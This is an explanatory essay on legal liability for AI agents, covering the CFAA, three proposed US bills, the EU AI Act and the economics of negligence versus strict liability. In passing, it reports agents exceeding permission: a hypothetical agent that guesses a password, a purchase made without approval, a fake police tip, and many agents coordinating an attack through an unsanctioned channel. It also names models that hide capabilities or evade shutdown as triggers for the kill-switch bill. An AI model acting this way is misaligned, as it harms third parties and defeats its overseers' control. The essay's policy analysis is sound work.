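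None of the three proposals mainly regulates capabilities. An agent needs no unusual ability to buy a printer, and the danger comes from the account and card its user has given it. The right of access in Warner's bill doesn't regulate outputs, capabilities or the development process, because it applies to the website instead of the AI system. The three proposals also don't settle who pays when an agent causes harm that nobody intended, which other bills address. None had become law by early December 2026, and the two bills, like the AI LEAD Act, will lapse in January unless Congress passes them before then.

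### Agents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system treat autonomy as a matter of degree. A system needs only some independence from human involvement to qualify, and Tarn's shopping agent easily has enough. The agent's underlying model may also have to meet the rules for general-purpose models, including the duties on systemic risk if the model is capable enough.

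Shopping isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duties for high-risk systems wouldn't apply to Tarn's agent, though they would apply to an agent that screened job applicants once they take effect. Ruth has no duties as a deployer, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Each country's contract law, not the Act, determines whether she has to pay for forty printers.

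Since August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If Tarn's agent emails a clerk at the printer shop to negotiate a discount, the clerk should learn that an AI system wrote the message. If the agent fills in the shop's order form, the duty probably doesn't apply, because the agent is interacting with another computer rather than a person.

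## Bills that would make companies liable for what agents do

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking law that Amazon invoked against Perplexity, punishes people who intentionally break into computers. But an agent can break into a computer even if nobody meant it to. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent made by Tarn, the fictional developer, to compare suppliers' prices. One supplier shows its prices only to registered dealers, so the agent guesses a dealer's password and logs in. A person who did this would probably have committed a crime. But the shop owner only wanted a price list, and Tarn's engineers had never heard of the supplier.

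Some CFAA offenses cover reckless or even accidental damage, but they still require an intentional break-in. A prosecutor therefore can't use them against someone who was merely careless about what an agent might do. The agent's own aims can't supply that intent, because the Act applies to people, and the appeals court in the Perplexity case treated the agent as a tool. A victim who sues under the Act has to prove the same intent. The Act also bars suits under it for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, which would be the supplier's most natural claim against Tarn.

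Intent is harder to judge when a developer runs agents in large numbers. If tests show that one agent in 10,000 breaks into something, a company that starts a million of them can expect about 100 break-ins. A prosecutor could argue that a company intends a result it knows is practically certain. The company would answer that it did not intend the break-ins and tried to prevent them.

### Whether existing law is enough

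The Trump administration would rely mainly on lawsuits under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that this works better than new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". That goes further than existing law, under which a careful developer often owes nothing.

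In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm. The problem of intent seems to apply to the fake tip as well as to hacking, since laws against false police reports generally punish people who know the report is false.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, took a middle position at a Senate hearing on September 30. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes him calling the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. He thought state tort law, which includes negligence, and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could already support civil cases. But he warned that having to prove intent, a standard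 written for human perpetrators, could limit criminal cases.

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed two changes. Congress could amend the CFAA to let people sue developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack. It could also make developers and deployers strictly liable for serious physical injury or death tied to such an attack. The Hugging Face break-in is not known to have injured anyone, so the second change would not have applied to it.

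Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, has less confidence in existing law. He told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable". A victim can also have no civil claim if the developer and the user both took reasonable care. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a case from February 2025 in which OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his permission, although OpenAI had built a safeguard against unapproved purchases. Haykel concludes that agents may cause harm even when nobody has been grossly negligent.

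Defendants in California can no longer argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The supplier would still have to prove what Tarn did wrong. A negligence claim might also fail because the law usually bars such claims for purely financial losses, like the cost of investigating a break-in and replacing passwords.

### Three answers from Congress

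| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sens. Hawley (R) and Murphy (D) | Rep. Trahan (D) | Reps. Lieu (D) and Moran (R) |
| Basis for penalizing a company | Poor safeguards on an agent it knew or should have known could hack, or reckless deployment | Harm caused by its agent, even if it took reasonable care | Failure to maintain a shutdown mechanism or meet the bill's other duties |
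| Consequence | Criminal penalties and civil liability | Civil liability | Fines of up to $20 million a day |
| Latest reported step | Announced October 1, 2026 | Discussion draft released October 7, 2026 | Introduced July 23, 2026 |

Hawley, who also co-sponsors the AI LEAD Act on defective AI products, says his new bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill would amend the CFAA to make a developer liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. This suggests a stricter test for developers than recklessness, which normally means ignoring a known risk, because "should have known" is the language of negligence.

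Nearly every capable model would meet the part about ability, since in Anthropic's tests even the small Haiku model could write the same exploit code as Fable. Most cases would therefore depend on the safeguards. The supplier could argue that Tarn should have stopped its agent from trying any password the user hadn't provided. A developer that publishes its model's weights would find the test harder to satisfy, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

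Murphy says executives could go to prison. Criminal punishment without intent is unusual, but it has a precedent in food law. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove only that he had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to. But he paid only a small fine, and courts may read a statute more narrowly when the penalty is prison. The Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would also prevent prosecutors from charging OpenAI with the new offenses over the July attack.

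Reports conflict on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on October 1 that they had, but LaCasse wrote the next day that they were still planning to.

Under Trahan's draft, liability would not depend on safeguards. Targeted News Service gives the draft's full name as the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It is a discussion draft, a text that a legislator circulates for comment before introducing a bill. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers strictly liable for harm. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The supplier is a third party because it has no contract with Tarn and never agreed to let the agent in.

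Strict liability doesn't settle who should pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists a model maker, a cloud provider, a company that customized the agent and the user who gave it the task as candidates. A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and a victim could collect the full amount from any frontier developer in the chain. The bill exempts deployers, infrastructure providers and end users. A developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of the model.

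This would let victims collect without first working out each company's share. The exemption for deployers is harder to defend. A bank decides which accounts an agent can reach, and it would have less reason to limit that access if the developer had to pay for any harm.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, but it would not compensate victims. It would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue, and generally to models developed with at least $100 million worth of computing power, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* adds that the companies would have to report incidents and preserve forensic records.

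The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a company to use the switch. Politico lists the events that might justify an order:

- a model hides its capabilities or evades a shutdown order
- a model's conduct leads to at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- a loss-of-control scenario occurs

Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines the last of these as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer didn't intend. A developer's lack of intent is a defense under the CFAA, but under this bill it would be part of what allows the government to act. The definition doesn't require deaths or a minimum loss, so it could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It also gives officials wide discretion over what counts as risky.

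A company with $500 million in revenue would owe all of it after 25 days at the maximum fine, so it would have a strong reason to obey. But the order helps only if officials know that a model is out of control and which company runs it. It also does little about a model whose weights are public, because the developer can't switch off other people's copies. Shutting down a popular model would disrupt innocent customers, including foreign ones. According to Politico, Reuters reported the day before the bill appeared that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

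Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass the bill after the November election and before the new Congress begins, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). None of the three proposals had become law by early December, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will lapse.

### What each rule makes a developer pay

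The choice between negligence and strict liability affects companies' precautions less than people debating it suggest, at least when courts work well. Suppose Tarn can spend $5 million a year on isolating and monitoring its agents, and that doing so cuts the annual chance that they cause $200 million in harm to other companies from 5% to 1%.

Expected harm without the precaution: 5% × $200 million = $10 million

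Expected harm with the precaution: 1% × $200 million = $2 million

A company is negligent if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Judge Learned Hand defined negligence this way in a 1947 case about a runaway barge, and courts still refer to his definition. Under this test, a company would be negligent if it omitted a $5 million precaution that would prevent $8 million in expected harm.

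Under negligence, if Tarn spends the $5 million on the precaution, it owes nothing for any accidents that still happen. Without the precaution, it pays $10 million a year on average. Under strict liability, it pays an average of $7 million with the precaution, because it has to cover the remaining accidents, and $10 million without it. Tarn takes the precaution under either rule, but strict liability shifts the remaining $2 million in losses from the victims to Tarn.

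That $2 million can determine whether Tarn runs the agents at all. If they earn $6 million a year before these costs, Tarn makes $1 million under negligence, even though the precaution and the accidents together cost $7 million. Under strict liability, Tarn would lose $1 million and stop. That is an advantage of strict liability if the agents benefit only Tarn and its customers, but a disadvantage if they also help people who pay nothing, for example by finding software flaws that everyone can then repair.

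The difficulty of proving negligence is a stronger reason to prefer strict liability. To show negligence, a victim needs Tarn's test results and logs, and a court has to understand them. If victims could prove negligence in only 40% of cases, Tarn's expected payment for omitting the precaution would fall to $4 million, which is less than the precaution costs. Under strict liability, victims don't need that evidence, so Tarn would still take the precaution.

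Neither rule works if victims can't find out whose agent harmed them, as Hugging Face couldn't until OpenAI came forward. The table shows Tarn's expected yearly cost if investigators trace only one incident in four. It also shows the cost if they trace every incident but Tarn has only $20 million to pay claims, which is a tenth of the harm.

| | Negligence, no precaution | Negligence, precaution | Strict liability, no precaution | Strict liability, precaution |
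|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident traced, Tarn can pay in full | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million | $7 million |
| One incident in four traced | $2.5 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Every incident traced, Tarn has $20 million | $1 million | $5 million | $1 million | $5.2 million |

In the second and third cases, Tarn saves money by omitting the precaution under both rules, although the public loses. With these figures, Tarn would take the precaution under negligence if investigators traced more than half of incidents, but under strict liability they would have to trace more than 62.5%. Strict liability requires better tracing because care only reduces the payment, whereas under negligence a careful company owes nothing and so saves the whole expected payment.

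A court could correct for poor tracing by multiplying damages. If investigators trace one incident in four, charging Tarn $800 million for a $200 million harm would restore its incentive to be careful. But this works only if Tarn has $800 million. A company can't lose more than it owns, so a small one can ignore the multiplied damages just as it could ignore the original ones.

### Insurance, records and rules before harm

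Compulsory insurance can solve the problem of companies having too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. Under strict liability, an insurer that covered the full $200 million would charge Tarn about $10 million a year without the precaution and $2 million with it, ignoring overheads and profit. Tarn would then save $8 million on premiums by spending $5 million on the precaution, even though it has only $20 million of its own.

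This works only if the insurer can check that Tarn isolates and monitors its agents. Otherwise it has to charge the same premium whether or not Tarn takes these precautions, and Tarn has no reason to take them. Insurers would therefore want audits and access to logs. They would also have to set premiums with almost no data on past losses, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. US nuclear operators have to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a large accident, but the law also caps what they owe. A similar arrangement for AI would leave victims or taxpayers with the losses above the cap.

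Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should deal with harms too large to insure by awarding punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when a smaller accident reveals that a developer risked a much larger one. The company would then pay for the risk while it still had money. But a jury would have to estimate how close a modest break-in came to a catastrophe, and the Supreme Court has been suspicious of punitive damages more than nine times the victim's loss.

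Insurance doesn't make incidents easier to trace. If investigators identify the source of one incident in four, the insurer would expect to pay $2.5 million without the precaution and $0.5 million with it, so spending $5 million on the precaution would save Tarn only $2 million in premiums. Better records would help more, so the Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve forensic evidence could make liability more effective, even though the bill isn't mainly about liability. If records raised the share of traced incidents to three in four, Tarn would again take the precaution under either rule, provided it could pay in full.

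Haykel considers a no-fault fund, which would pay victims without deciding who was to blame. A fund that also covered untraced incidents could help people whom liability can't. But if every developer paid the same fee, companies would gain nothing by being careful. Haykel also considers giving companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for audits and disclosure. This would reward precautions that an auditor could see, but it would leave some victims without compensation.

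A rule that applies before any harm avoids both problems, because an inspector doesn't need to trace an attack or collect $200 million. If inspections caught half of the companies that omitted the precaution, a fine above $10 million would make it cheaper to comply, and Tarn could afford it. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, so a single violation would cost less than the precaution even if the state caught every company that omitted it.

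The regulator would have to know which precautions are worth requiring. If the same precaution cost $9 million, requiring it would waste $1 million a year. Liability lets Tarn use its own knowledge of the costs, which is why Shavell's economic analysis favors combining liability with regulation. Some legislators want stronger rules in advance. A Senate draft that Reuters described in September would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require secure testing before deployment (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

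Hawley and Murphy's criminal penalties would also deter people whom the CLAIM Act's damages can't fully deter, either because they couldn't pay for the harm or because an insurer would pay for them. But prosecutors would still have to find out whose agent caused the harm and prove their case beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Replacing intent with an objective standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that today's AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so a law that depends on intent might excuse everyone who uses them. They argue that the law should hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible and judge them by objective standards, which don't depend on what anyone was thinking.

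Ayres and Balkin describe two ways to do this, both familiar from older law. A court can presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it can disregard intent and either require a standard of conduct, such as reasonable care, or impose strict liability. The first approach would let a court treat the guessed password as an intentional break-in, because logging in with someone else's password foreseeably gives access without permission. Under a reasonable care standard, the court would instead ask whether Tarn took reasonable steps to prevent it.

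Their reasoning is persuasive when an agent replaces an employee. US law generally holds a company criminally responsible if an employee commits a crime on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. If a Tarn employee guessed the supplier's password to finish an assignment, Tarn could face prosecution even if its managers knew nothing. If an agent guessed the password instead, no employee would have had the intent the crime requires. Ayres and Balkin argue that a company shouldn't be able to reduce its legal duties by replacing a person with software.

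One objection is that intent separates attacks from accidents, and automated programs cause many accidents. An agent that visits a million web pages may open some that their owners meant to keep private but failed to protect. If the law presumed intent from the result, each of those visits could become a crime. Strict civil liability would be less severe, because an owner who lost nothing would have little to claim. Objective standards are therefore easier to justify for compensation than for prison, and a legislature could adopt them for civil cases while keeping a higher standard for criminal ones.

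Another difficulty is deciding what each party could have foreseen. Tarn knows far more about how its agents behave than the shop owner does, but only the shop owner knows what task the agent received. A court could judge each party by what a reasonable person in its position would have expected. The shop owner would then usually not be liable for asking an agent to compare prices, unless earlier tasks had shown that the agent guessed passwords.

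Some agents also behave in ways that look intentional. METR found that more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. If future programs have intentions, part of Ayres and Balkin's premise will no longer hold. Their remedy could still apply, since an agent that intended to break in still wouldn't have money to compensate anyone. A separate model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would also bar any defense based on a model's apparent intent.

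### Agents designed to follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes making agents themselves obey the law. An agent would be loyal to its user but refuse illegal tasks, even if the user insisted. The paper makes this case for high-stakes settings, above all government, and for core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Employees can normally stop an official from spying on political opponents by refusing to help, but an obedient AI workforce would remove that protection.

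The proposal would impose legal duties on agents without giving them rights, so that developers and courts could ask whether an agent had broken a law. Older proposals would have translated statutes into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue this is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language. Tarn's agent could recognize that guessing a dealer's password might be illegal and ask the shop owner to apply for a dealer account instead.

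The proposal still depends on objective standards. If an agent has no intentions, it can't violate a law that forbids only intentional break-ins, so it could guess passwords while technically obeying the law. Its developer would have to train it to avoid acts that would be illegal if a person did them with the usual knowledge and purpose.

Following the law can also be difficult when courts disagree about what it is, as they did over Perplexity's shopping assistant. An agent would have had to either refuse purchases that later appeared lawful or risk breaking the law. The problem is worse when an agent serves a user in one country through a computer in another. Some governments also have laws that a decent employee would refuse to enforce, such as laws against criticizing the ruler. Limiting the duty to core criminal law avoids many of these conflicts, but somebody has to decide which laws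 are core.

Training also doesn't reliably make an agent obey the law. The developer can't test every situation or control what other people do with published weights. Developers sometimes weaken a model's refusals for a test, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. A law-following agent would be safest in ordinary use, but safely testing its most dangerous abilities would still depend on isolating it and on staff stopping the test when an alarm goes off.
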